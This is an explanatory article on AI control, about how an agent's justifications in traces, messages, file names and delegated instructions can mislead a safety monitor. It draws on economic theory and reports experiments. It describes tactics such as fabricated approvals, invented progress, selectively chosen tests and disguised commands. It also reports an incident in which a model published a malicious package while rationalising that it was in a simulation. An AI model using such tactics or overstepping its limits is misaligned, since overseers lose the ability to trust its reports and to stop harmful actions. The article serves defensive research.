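# When an AI agent's own justifications sway the monitor that checks it

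## What a monitor reads, and where the agent's justifications enter

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Nobody can yet guarantee that such a model will behave as its operators intend, and the operators cannot read everything it does. Many operators therefore use a second model, the monitor, to read the agent's actions and stop or flag any that look harmful. But the agent wrote much of what the monitor reads, including reasons why an action is fine. A justification is any text by the agent that presents its action as correct, authorised or harmless, whether sincere or not. In-band persuasion happens when a justification in the material the monitor is judging shifts its verdict.

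Monitoring of this sort belongs to a field called AI control. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the field as designing protocols that keep a deployment safe even if the model is scheming, which means hiding a strategy for pursuing goals other than its developers'. Besides monitoring, control measures include human approval for consequential actions, limits on access to sensitive resources, and the ability to shut the deployment down. Researchers in the field call the agent the untrusted model and the monitor the trusted model. "Trusted" means only that people rely on the monitor to judge honestly, and the monitor can still be wrong.

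### Why the monitor is often the weaker model

The strongest model available may be a poor choice of monitor because it is usually the one whose honesty is in doubt. UK AISI's research agenda *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming* describes trusted models as less capable than their untrusted counterparts, and expects that as models grow more competent, it will become less clear whether anyone can trust them not to scheme. A weak model is easier to trust partly because it can't keep up a long deception.

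Cost is also a reason to keep monitoring light, since a monitor may have to check thousands of actions a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer for a coding agent that first gives a single yes or no, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it flagged. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier research had also mostly relied on lighter monitors, prompting less capable models to do the job.

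None of this makes the weaker model safe to rely on. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities, still lists as an open problem how humans and weaker, relatively trusted systems can monitor smarter untrusted ones. It adds that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models either. The agent may also have spent hours inside a system that the monitor sees only briefly, so the agent's explanation can contain facts that the monitor needs and cannot work out alone. That is why justifications are worth reading and why a false one can do damage.

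### Where the agent's words get in

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free up disk space on a server. The agent lists the databases, picks a large one named `orders_eu`, and prepares the command `dropdb orders_eu`, which would permanently delete it. The agent also notes that the database is "a staging copy the owner has approved" for deletion. A staging copy is a duplicate used for testing, so losing one does little harm. But the engineer's request mentioned neither this database nor its owner. The database may not be a staging copy, and the owner may not have approved its deletion.

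The note can reach a monitor by several routes. The most discussed is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Korbak and colleagues explain that developers train a model's visible output to look helpful and harmless, but in models built to reason at length, training mostly rewards the final result and leaves the trace without direct supervision. The trace may therefore still contain an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. This makes a remark about a staging copy better evidence in the trace than in a message to the user, but only somewhat, because some training pressure reaches the trace indirectly.

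The advantage may also be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' reports up to October 2026. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what it sees. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable and much better able to control what appears in its trace. A model would struggle to write a deliberately misleading trace without that control, though having it does not mean the model will use it to mislead.

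Justifications can also reach the monitor through the agent's messages, such as "I'm removing a staging copy the owner has approved." Another route is the tool-call description, a short free-text label that the agent attaches to a command, such as "delete approved staging copy". A monitor's designers can remove the messages and descriptions fairly easily because both are separate from the action itself.

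The action itself can also contain justifications. If the agent puts the command in a script, it can add a comment above the line ("staging only, owner approved") and name the script `remove_approved_staging.sh`. If it saves the script to a code repository, it also writes a commit message, which records what the change does and why. Variable names, branch names and other file names can carry justifications too. A filter that deletes the agent's prose and keeps the executable command may leave all of this text in place. It can't delete all of it, because the monitor often needs a name to tell what the command acts on.

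Delegation is the easiest route to overlook. Many agents give parts of a job to sub-agents, which are other copies or models that follow the first agent's instructions. Suppose an agent tells a sub-agent to delete `orders_eu`, "the staging copy whose owner has approved". A monitor watching the sub-agent finds that sentence where it would normally find the user's request, so the agent's claim has the standing of a human's order. Anthropic handles this by reviewing the task when the agent delegates it, while the record still shows that the agent chose it.

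All these routes exploit the same feature of language models. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, surveyed attacks on and through judges, models that score or rank the output of other models. They define a judge as a function

*R* = *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*, *C*),

where *X* is the material to evaluate, *C* the context (instructions, criteria, examples), θ the model's parameters and *R* the verdict. A monitor fits the same form, with the agent's action and its surroundings as *X* and the safety rules as *C*. The justification belongs to *X*: it is something to be judged. But the model processes *X* and *C* as one run of text, and nothing in the mechanism stops a sentence in *X* from working as information to judge by. Most experiments on this weakness use judges of answer quality or task success, so they bear on monitors only by analogy.

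### The same deletion in three views

Designers choose what a monitor receives. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the candidates: the prompt, the agent's actions, its final output, its neural network's activations, and its reasoning trace. Davies and Bearman want developers to report how well monitors perform with only the actions, only the trace, and everything.

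A full-view monitor reads the agent's actions, reasoning and explanations. In the example, it sees the engineer's request, the trace in which the agent concludes "staging", the message, the label and the command. It reads the same claim perhaps three times and could mistake the repetition for corroboration, though every instance comes from one source. But if the trace contains a line such as "can't find any approval, but the name looks like staging", the full-view monitor will see it, while a monitor without access to the trace will not.

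A behaviour-only monitor sees what the agent did but not its reasoning or explanations. Here it sees a request to free up disk space, followed by `dropdb orders_eu`, but not the words "staging" or "approved". It would probably block the command as an irreversible deletion of something the user never named, and would be just as likely to block it if the agent's note were true. Designers create this view by stripping, which means deleting the agent's natural language before the monitor reads the record.

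Behaviour-only setups differ in what they remove, which matters when comparing results. Anthropic's auto mode strips tool outputs as well as prose, leaving the user's messages and the bare commands. In a separate test on a different monitor, Anthropic removed the reasoning but kept the tool results. With tool results, a monitor might detect that `orders_eu` has two hundred live connections, which would be odd for a staging copy. Without them, it cannot check whether the agent found the name in a listing or made it up.

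A monitor can also read a paraphrase, in which another model has reworded the agent's text while keeping its meaning: "According to the agent, the database is a test duplicate and the person responsible agreed to its removal." This keeps both of the agent's claims but removes the original phrasing, including its confidence, its emphasis and any hidden pattern in the choice of words. Paraphrasing could therefore help a monitor that was swayed by tone, but it does little for one that accepted the claimed approval as fact.

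### Neighbouring problems

Prompt injections come from an outsider instead of the agent. The outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output, and a model that reads them obeys. For example, someone might leave a text file on the server that declares every database ending in `_eu` obsolete and orders their deletion. The file could mislead both the agent and a monitor that reads it, which is the main reason Anthropic's reviewer never receives tool outputs. The two problems overlap when the agent repeats the planted claim in its own words, because the monitor then receives the outsider's lie as the agent's justification. They also overlap when the agent itself writes an order to the monitor, such as a demand to approve. UK AISI lists resistance to such attacks, embedded in the agent's output, among the improvements that trusted monitors need. Unlike an order, which is meant to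 replace the monitor's instructions, a justification gives a reason why the action satisfies them.

If the agent disguises the database deletion by putting it in a script called `rotate_logs.sh`, the monitor may allow it without detecting the deletion. With persuasion, the monitor detects the deletion and allows it anyway. Anthropic addresses disguise by instructing its reviewer to judge what a script does and to treat a chain of commands as one action. A monitor can follow these instructions perfectly and still accept a false claim that the deletion was approved. Disguise and persuasion can also overlap, since a script name like `remove_approved_staging.sh` both describes the action and argues for allowing it.

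In collusion, the monitor passes the deletion because it is cooperating with the agent, not because it has been fooled. This could happen, for example, when both are copies of one model and respond to a shared signal. Davies and Bearman distinguish two requirements, that a monitor be free of collusion and that it withstand rationalisation in the text it reads. Using a separate, trusted model as the monitor reduces the risk of collusion but not the risk from rationalisation, which may well be greater if that model is weaker.

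### Deliberate and sincere justifications

An agent can persuade a monitor without intending to. It might call `orders_eu` "staging" to get a command through, despite having evidence that it is the live customer database, or it might write the same thing because it misread the server. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: deliberate misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own; prompt injection; honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test one; and overeagerness, where the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow. Anthropic tuned its reviewer for the last two because it had real examples of them. Both can occur without any hostile reasoning for a monitor to find.

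Biased reasoning, as Anthropic calls it in a September 2026 assessment of four security incidents, falls between a lie and an honest mistake. The model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that favour justifying what it is doing. In the worst of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise. Its prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given the model access to the real internet. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its trace that everything around it was simulated.

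In July Anthropic more or less said that this belief was sincere. In September it withdrew the claim, conceding that it had relied too heavily on the model's own words. Its investigators had since shown the individual tool outputs, without the preceding context, to fresh instances of the same model, which were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The investigators also altered the evidence and reran the model from points within the session. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because its behavior responded so little to the evidence, the stated belief looks more like a rationalization than the actual reason for what it did. Yet Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and its evidence from the model's internal activations was weak.

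The agent's reasoning still had a large effect on a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the session afterwards, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. This is only one session and one monitor, but it shows that a justification can mislead a monitor even when it wasn't written to influence one. Defenders therefore can't rely on searching the agent's text for signs of deceit and trusting whatever passes, because an agent that has convinced itself may leave no such signs.

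### Two error rates

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it blocks or flags. In an invented example, one monitor judges 1,000 proposed actions, 20 of them harmful, once without the agent's justifications and once with them.

| Monitor's view | Harmful, passed | Harmful, blocked | Acceptable, passed | Acceptable, blocked | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
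|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 4 | 16 | 931 | 49 | 4/20 = 20% | 49/980 = 5% |
| Full view | 10 | 10 | 960 | 20 | 10/20 = 50% | 20/980 ≈ 2% |

When the monitor sees the agent's justifications, it makes 30 errors instead of 53, and its overall accuracy rises from 94.7% to 97%. But it also lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. Because harmful actions are rare, overall accuracy mostly reflects how the monitor treats harmless ones, so a study that reports only accuracy could record persuasion as an improvement. Even reporting the miss and false alarm rates separately leaves some doubt about the cause, because a monitor that became more lenient for any reason would also miss more harmful actions and raise fewer false alarms.

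The usual names for these errors can confuse readers because their meanings depend on what counts as a "positive". In work on monitoring, a positive is normally an alarm, so a harmful action that gets through is a false negative. Anthropic uses the terms this way for auto mode. In papers where a judge decides whether an agent completed its task, a positive is normally a success, so a failed run that the judge passes is a false positive. A "false-positive rate of 20%" can therefore mean that a monitor interrupted a fifth of the harmless work or that a judge approved a fifth of the failures.

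## Theory: when a checker should listen to the party it checks

A monitor that believed everything the agent wrote would catch very little, but disbelieving all of it would lead the monitor to block a lot of harmless work. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem for decades, with salesmen, prosecutors and expert advisers instead of AI agents. They have worked out fairly exactly when a justification deserves weight, but most of their results assume an ideal listener, which no real monitor is.

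### What a good justification is worth

A justification is evidence only if it accompanies benign actions more often (or less often) than harmful ones. Bayes' rule turns that into a number. In odds form:

odds of harm after reading = odds of harm before reading × P(justification | harmful) / P(justification | benign)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it is below 1, the justification is reassuring. If it is exactly 1, the justification leaves the odds unchanged, however convincing it sounds. Milgrom (1981) calls this a neutral signal in *Good News and Bad News*.

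Suppose that 1 in 100 actions of some kind is harmful, given everything else the monitor can see, such as the command itself. Agents give a good justification for 90% of the benign actions and 30% of the harmful ones. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99. A good justification has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 297, a probability of about 0.34%. Without a good justification, the ratio is 70/10 and the probability of harm rises to 6.6%. In this example, the absence of a good justification shifts the odds more than its presence does.

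Suppose the monitor blocks any action with more than a 0.5% chance of harm, which is the right threshold if passing a harmful action is 199 times as bad as blocking a benign one. It then passes the justified actions and blocks the rest. If the agents behind harmful actions learn to justify them 90% of the time, as often as agents behind benign actions do, the likelihood ratio becomes 1 and a justified action is again harmful with probability 1%. A monitor that still uses the old rates computes 0.34% as before, so it passes every justified harmful action.

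The table works this out for 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, with the cost of one wrongly blocked action as the unit.

| Share of harmful actions with a good justification | Monitor | Harmful, passed | Benign, blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Reads justifications, uses the right rates | 30 | 990 | 6,960 |
| 30% | Never sees justifications | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 90% | Reads justifications, uses the old rates | 90 | 990 | 18,900 |
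| 90% | Reads justifications, uses the right rates | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 90% | Never sees justifications | 0 | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The monitor that is never shown justifications blocks every action. This is drastic, although "block" could just mean sending the action to a human. It still does better than the out-of-date monitor when more than about 45% of harmful actions come with a good justification.

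The out-of-date monitor also has almost no way to detect the change from its own inputs, because the share of all actions that arrive with a good justification rises only from 89.4% to 90%. Someone has to find out which actions were harmful and count again.

### Why extra text can hurt a real monitor

In the table, the monitor that reads justifications and uses the right rates never does worse than the one that can't see them. This is an instance of a general result by the statistician David Blackwell. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) treats an experiment as a set of probability distributions over what an observer might see, one for each possible state of the world. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, an observer can achieve with A any expected losses they can achieve with B.

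Blackwell proved that signal A is more informative than signal B whenever someone who sees A could produce B from it by discarding or scrambling part of it, without knowing the true state. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the richer signal can always ignore the extra information and follow whatever rule they would have used without it. Stripping is a form of scrambling because it replaces every justification with the same blank. Paraphrasing is too, if the rewriting model works only from text that the monitor could have read itself. An ideal monitor therefore can't gain from either.

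The comparison is easier to test when there are only two states, here harmful and benign. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) notes that it then depends only on the two kinds of error. For a monitor, the fuller view must allow a miss rate at least as low as the narrower view does at any given false-alarm rate.

Withholding text can help when a monitor doesn't know how often each signal appears in each state. Blackwell's result assumes an observer who knows these rates. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the later literature on persuasion, likewise limits that literature to decision-makers who understand how the information was generated and respond by Bayes' rule. The out-of-date monitor doesn't know the rates, and any monitor would find them hard to know, because the agent writes the justifications and can change the rates. A monitor trained on text by mostly sincere engineers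 will presumably have learned the rates for sincere engineers.

A monitor that knows the rates can still go wrong by putting too much weight on what it reads. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives a small example that carries over to monitoring. Say an action is as likely to be benign as harmful. Blocking it is worth 0, and allowing it is worth 20 if it is benign and −30 if it is harmful, so the monitor should allow it only when at least 60% sure that it is benign. A mildly reassuring message should raise that confidence from 50% to about 56%, so the monitor should still block the action. A monitor that overreacts raises its confidence to 62.5%, allows the action, and loses about 1.9 on average. Without the message, it would have blocked the action and lost nothing.

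Underreacting to evidence is much safer than overreacting. Whitmeyer, citing earlier work, points out that a decision-maker who moves only part of the way towards the correct belief never does worse than with no information at all, whereas for one who overreacts there are always decisions in which the loss is arbitrarily large. This is a reason to tell monitors to discount whatever the agent writes, and discounting does protect them when the agent's justification is weak evidence. But if the justification carries no information, the monitor should not move at all, so any movement is an overreaction and discounting only reduces the damage.

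A cautious monitor can also do worse when the text is more detailed. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the decision-maker moves exactly halfway towards the correct belief. It earns 5 on average from a coarse signal and about 4.6 from a finer one, because it fails to act on a moderately good result that the coarse signal had grouped with a very good one. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct belief in the same way whatever the signal, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and always helps with at least one possible decision. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, with an exception only for rules that are "essentially" Bayesian.

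Whitmeyer also observes that a decision-maker who judges by their own mistaken beliefs will always rate having some information at least as highly as having none. Asking the monitor whether an explanation was useful is therefore unreliable, because a monitor that the agent has misled will sincerely report that the explanation helped.

### Claims the monitor cannot check

So far we have assumed numbers for the justification rates, but if the agent chooses its words with the monitor in mind, the rates depend on that choice. Economists have three standard models of this kind of communication. Frechette (2017) sorts them by whether the receiver can verify a message and whether the sender has committed in advance to a rule for what to send. The paper also presents a laboratory experiment that contains all three models as special cases.

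Cheap talk involves no verification or commitment, and the sender can send any message, whatever the truth, without direct penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic analysis. A sender knows some quantity, a receiver picks a response to the sender's message, and the two disagree somewhat about the best response. The paper studies equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone and the receiver's beliefs fit what the sender does. In these equilibria, the sender divides the range of possible quantities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one.

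Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, works through a simple case that fits monitoring well enough. Suppose an action's safety ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the monitor grants a matching amount of freedom. The agent always wants slightly more freedom than the action's safety warrants. If it wants 0.1 more, it can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The monitor responds by granting 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. An agent whose action has a safety of exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Finer reports would not be credible because agents near a boundary would round up. With a bias of 0.01, the agent can credibly report up to seven grades of safety, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, its reports can't convey any information about safety.

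Most monitors give a verdict instead of a grade, which makes the problem worse. Wolitzky notes that if the sender always wants the same one of two actions, its message carries no information in any equilibrium. Suppose an agent wants `orders_eu` gone whether or not the owner approved. Its claim that "the owner approved" then tells an ideal monitor nothing if the monitor can't look it up, because an agent with no approval can write the same sentence just as easily. The 90%-and-90% half of the Bayes example is based on this case.

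Unverifiable claims can still be informative. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses cheap-talk theory as a benchmark for language models that give advice, reports that in earlier experiments less information got through as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverged. An agent that mostly shares the user's aims can therefore tell the monitor quite a lot, but the monitor doesn't know whether it is dealing with such an agent. The cheap-talk model also assumes that the sender knows the truth, whereas an agent that has misread the server can sincerely report an approval that never happened.

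The approval problem has a partial solution. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer chooses. The seller can credibly tell the buyer which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By analogy, a monitor might learn more by asking an agent which of two plans is safer than by asking whether one plan is safe. But this depends on the agent not caring which plan is approved, and an agent with a hidden goal would have a strong preference.

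### Claims the monitor can look up

Disclosure models assume that the sender may keep quiet or be vague but cannot lie, because the receiver can check. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify the doctor's claim, mainly because it is too vague for anyone to know what would count as checking it.

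The same contrast applies to the agent's note about `orders_eu`. "The owner has approved" is like the doctor's boast because it doesn't include the owner's name, the date or where the approval is recorded. "Dana Ruiz approved deletion in ticket 4417 on Tuesday" is more like the diamond's weight, provided the monitor can open the ticket system. Without that access, the monitor can't check the specific claim either, and that claim is probably more persuasive than the vague one. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the monitor's tools as much as on the agent's wording, and a designer can turn cheap talk into disclosure by giving the monitor a way to check it.

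Grossman showed that when checking is free, the receiver can infer what the sender withholds. Suppose a seller has a sealed box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and reports the true number. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

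A monitor should therefore assume that there is no approval if the agent could easily have attached an approval record and hasn't. This rule is much better than judging how plausible the explanation sounds, but it has limits. Milgrom acknowledges that his result requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, as though the buyer could check the claim "I have reported everything I know". An agent might search for an approval, find an email refusing it, and mention neither. If the monitor can't see the search, it can't tell that the agent withheld anything.

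Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* facts, which is roughly the position of a small monitor with a long record. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he has heard, so he isn't fooled. A monitor shown five reassuring lines from a log of two hundred should likewise treat the other 195 as no more reassuring than the weakest of the five, though it seems doubtful that many monitors do.

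Where quality is too expensive to check, Grossman turns to warranties. A buyer can't inspect how well a car was built but can see whether it breaks down, so a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns arouses suspicion. An agent can't offer a refund, but it can often accept a version of the action that does little harm if its claim is false, such as renaming the database now and deleting it in a month. If `orders_eu` really is an unused copy, waiting does almost no harm, so an agent that argues hard for immediate deletion gives the monitor some reason to be suspicious.

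Checkable evidence doesn't prove good intentions, either. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a sender with its own agenda can do better with verifiable messages than with cheap talk in some cases, and worse in others. Real justifications also tend to mix verifiable claims with cheap talk. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, note that one strong, checkable fact can shift beliefs about facts that nobody has checked. Suppose the agent writes that `orders_eu` was created from a backup in March and that its owner has approved the deletion. The monitor confirms the creation date, and may then trust the claim about approval more than it should.

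### True reports from tests the agent chose

Even if a report is entirely true and the monitor can see all of it, the agent may have chosen which tests to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses an investigation and must report its result honestly to a receiver who knows exactly how the investigation works.

Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfect investigation she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. A result that points to guilt is then right half the time, which meets the judge's threshold, so she convicts 60% of defendants. She knows that 70%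 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she still has no better option than to follow the evidence. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

The same reasoning applies to the monitor with the 0.5% threshold. The agent picks a test that every benign action passes and that catches 51 of the 100 harmful ones. Among the 9,949 actions that pass, 49 are harmful, or 0.49%, so an ideal monitor allows them all. For a coding agent, the test might be a suite that really runs and passes but covers only the parts of the program where the agent has hidden nothing.

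But 49 is also the maximum, because an ideal monitor with this threshold needs about 199 benign actions for every harmful one it lets through, and there are only 9,900 benign actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game, including cheap talk and disclosure, than it gains by designing the investigation. This limits how far anyone can persuade a Bayesian receiver. The limit doesn't protect the out-of-date monitor, which passed 90 of the 100 harmful actions and would have passed all of them if the agents had justified every one.

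The assumption that the sender must report honestly is strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it for cases such as clinical trials, where researchers register the design before they enrol anyone. A platform's log of tool calls, if the agent cannot edit it, comes fairly close because the monitor sees which tests ran and what they returned. If the agent can run tests out of sight and quote only the good results, the situation is the one Milgrom describes, and nobody can detect the concealment. In both cases, a defender gains by taking the choice of tests away from the agent. Another option is to add a rival adviser, which is the idea behind debate between models. Wolitzky shows that two senders who can contradict each other may reveal everything in cases where one alone would not.

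### What only experiments can measure

None of these models gives the likelihood ratio for a real agent. Estimating it requires collecting harmful and benign actions by that agent and counting how often each kind comes with a good justification. The estimate may become outdated, because a new model, or training that rewards getting past the monitor, could push the ratio towards 1, as in the Bayes example.

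The theoretical models also don't show how far a given monitor falls short of the ideal. Mahmud and colleagues provide some early evidence from a game between language models. A sender mixes checkable and uncheckable claims about a job candidate, an insurance claim or a used car, and a receiver with a limited budget for checking tries to determine the truth. Across five language models, those that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, and vice versa, so skill at arguing a case may not come with skill at resisting one. Senders switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the scope for checking changed. Receivers improved when the researchers gave them a written playbook drawn from earlier games, which suggests that at least part of their weakness was poor strategy. The receivers were estimating facts, not deciding whether to allow an action, so the results apply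 to monitors only by analogy.

Blackwell's result also provides a way to test whether a monitor misuses the agent's justifications, even when nobody knows how informative they are. An evaluator runs the same monitor with and without the agent's text and compares miss rates at equal false-alarm rates. If the monitor misses more with the text, it is misusing the text, because an ideal monitor could have ignored it. Anthropic's replay of the PyPI incident, in which its monitor flagged far fewer actions when it could see the reasoning, looks like a failure of this kind. But a single harmful session gives no false-alarm rate, so the monitor may have been flagging more actions of every kind, harmful or not, when it couldn't see the reasoning.

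## Experiments that change only the words while the action stays the same

Justifications are fairly easy to study by experiment, because a researcher can change an agent's words without changing its actions. If a judge then changes its verdict, the words are the likely cause. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), from the University of Michigan, LG AI Research and the University of Illinois, applies this method to agents that carry out tasks on websites. Its judges decide whether an agent completed its task, not whether it did harm.

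### Rewriting a web agent's reasoning

Each step of a run consists of an observation *o* (usually a screenshot), a piece of reasoning *c*, and an action *a*, such as a click. A run of *K* steps is then

*T* = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>), …, (*o*<sub>K</sub>, *c*<sub>K</sub>, *a*<sub>K</sub>).

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite every *c* in the failed runs, using only what the agent had seen up to that step, and left every *o* and *a* alone. If *T*′ is the rewritten run, the judgment flip rate of a judge *J* is

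flip rate = P(*J*(*T*′) = success | *J*(*T*) = failure).

The flip rate is the share of runs that the judge correctly failed at first but passes once the reasoning has changed. A judge that wavers at random would have a flip rate above zero even if nobody rewrote anything. The paper also reports the change in the miss rate, which is the share of failed runs that the judge passes. This change is a safer measure because random flips in the two directions should roughly cancel.

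The experiment used 800 runs of 659 tasks, such as booking, shopping and looking things up. Labels for 300 of the runs came from an existing benchmark. GPT-5 labelled the other 500, and its labels matched one person's on a sample of 50 tasks. Nine models that can read screenshots acted as judges. Even with the original reasoning, they differed a lot in the share of failed runs they passed: 6% for o4-mini, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4, 29% for GPT-4o and 42% for Pixtral-12B.

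### Invented facts and confident style

The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning in five ways. Two changed only the style, one making the agent sound more competent and the other making it sound more careful and methodical. The other three changed the content. One invented progress, one blamed the website for made-up problems, and one redefined the task so that whatever the agent had done seemed to fit it.

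Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the miss rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. GPT-4o's flip rate was 42%, and its miss rate rose from 29% to about 56%. The reported rates imply that 360 of the 800 runs had failed, so GPT-4o went from passing 105 of them to about 203. The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" is a relative increase of this kind, not 90 points. Sounding more competent added 5 to 10 points, and sounding more careful had less effect.

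Stronger judges resisted the changed reasoning better, but not completely. Changing the reasoning to blame the website raised the miss rate by about 8 points for both Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, more than doubling o4-mini's low rate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary runs predicted its resistance poorly, since judges with similar overall scores differed widely once the reasoning changed.

In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March, but the agent clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the error and marked the run as a failure. After the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a false claim that it had picked the 30th, Gemini passed the run, although the wrong click was still in the record and could be caught without any extra tool. In other runs where the verdict flipped, judges accepted a thorough search in place of an answer or excused an unfinished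 task because of a made-up obstacle.

To test whether the judges were just bad at reading screenshots, the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions. Invented progress then raised GPT-4o's miss rate by 17.5 points, compared with 27.3 with screenshots, so trouble reading screenshots may explain some of the effect but probably not most of it.

In a smaller case study, two live agents built on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 web tasks. One was told to report problems plainly, the other to write confidently and present any problem as minor. They completed nearly the same share of tasks, but GPT-4o overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and GLM-4.1V overestimated it by 19.6. With 50 tasks, each gap amounts to only about ten runs. Some of the gap is also ordinary leniency, since GPT-4o passes many failures anyway. Playing down problems also changes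 more than style, because it withholds facts the judge could use, much as Milgrom's salesman does.

### Appeals to the judge

Some justifications are appeals to the grader that contain no information about the work itself. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven such appeals on 14 judges. Three were claims of support from the judge's own past verdicts, from majority opinion, and from an expert. The other four were flattery, a link between the solution and the judge's values, an emphasis on the writer's effort, and a plea for sympathy. The researchers had GPT-4o write flawed solutions to up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks, and people checked the solutions. The judges then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an appeal.

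The shifts were small. Among the four judges with detailed results, GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest, raising its score on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19 after an appeal to its past verdicts. GPT-4o's scores never rose by more than 4.2%, and they fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these wrong solutions around 4 out of 5 without any appeal, so its leniency was a much bigger problem than the appeals were.

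The paper's averages for each appeal also make persuasion look more reliable than it was, because they include only the cases in which scores rose. Claiming majority support raised scores by an average of 1.4% in the 11 of 24 cases where they rose, but lowered them by an average of about 0.7% across all 24. The average for appealing to past verdicts falls only from about 3.5% to 3.2% when all cases are included.

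Even a small shift can decide a close comparison. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two solutions to the same problem, adding an appeal to past verdicts to one of them raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. The other solution's win rate hardly changed, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins. Combining two appeals had a larger effect than using one, raising scores by up to 10.6%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant, and Llama 3.1 70B was swayed more often than the 8B version.

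### Tone, citations and majorities with 2026 judges

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these judges with newer models. Nobody appears to have repeated the web-agent experiment on the leading models of late 2026, but there is a fairly close repeat for appeals and tone. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran the same bias tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers had added a cue that shouldn't matter. The researchers also sent every original prompt twice and measured

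excess = share of verdicts that the cue changes − share that mere repetition changes.

This removes the random changes in verdict that a plain flip rate includes. A judge counted as biased only if the excess was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100.

Some of the older judges' weaknesses have almost disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older ones. None of the five favoured an answer because most people supposedly preferred it or a famous model had supposedly written it. They also marked answers down for padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

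Emotional tone and invented citations had as much effect as before, but they mostly counted against the answer that contained them. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that when an emotional rewrite changed a judge's verdict, the judge moved away from the rewritten answer 97% of the time. For invented citations, the figure was 89%. An agent that uses either to justify an action may therefore be more likely to have that action blocked, and so may an honest agent that happens to write in an odd tone.

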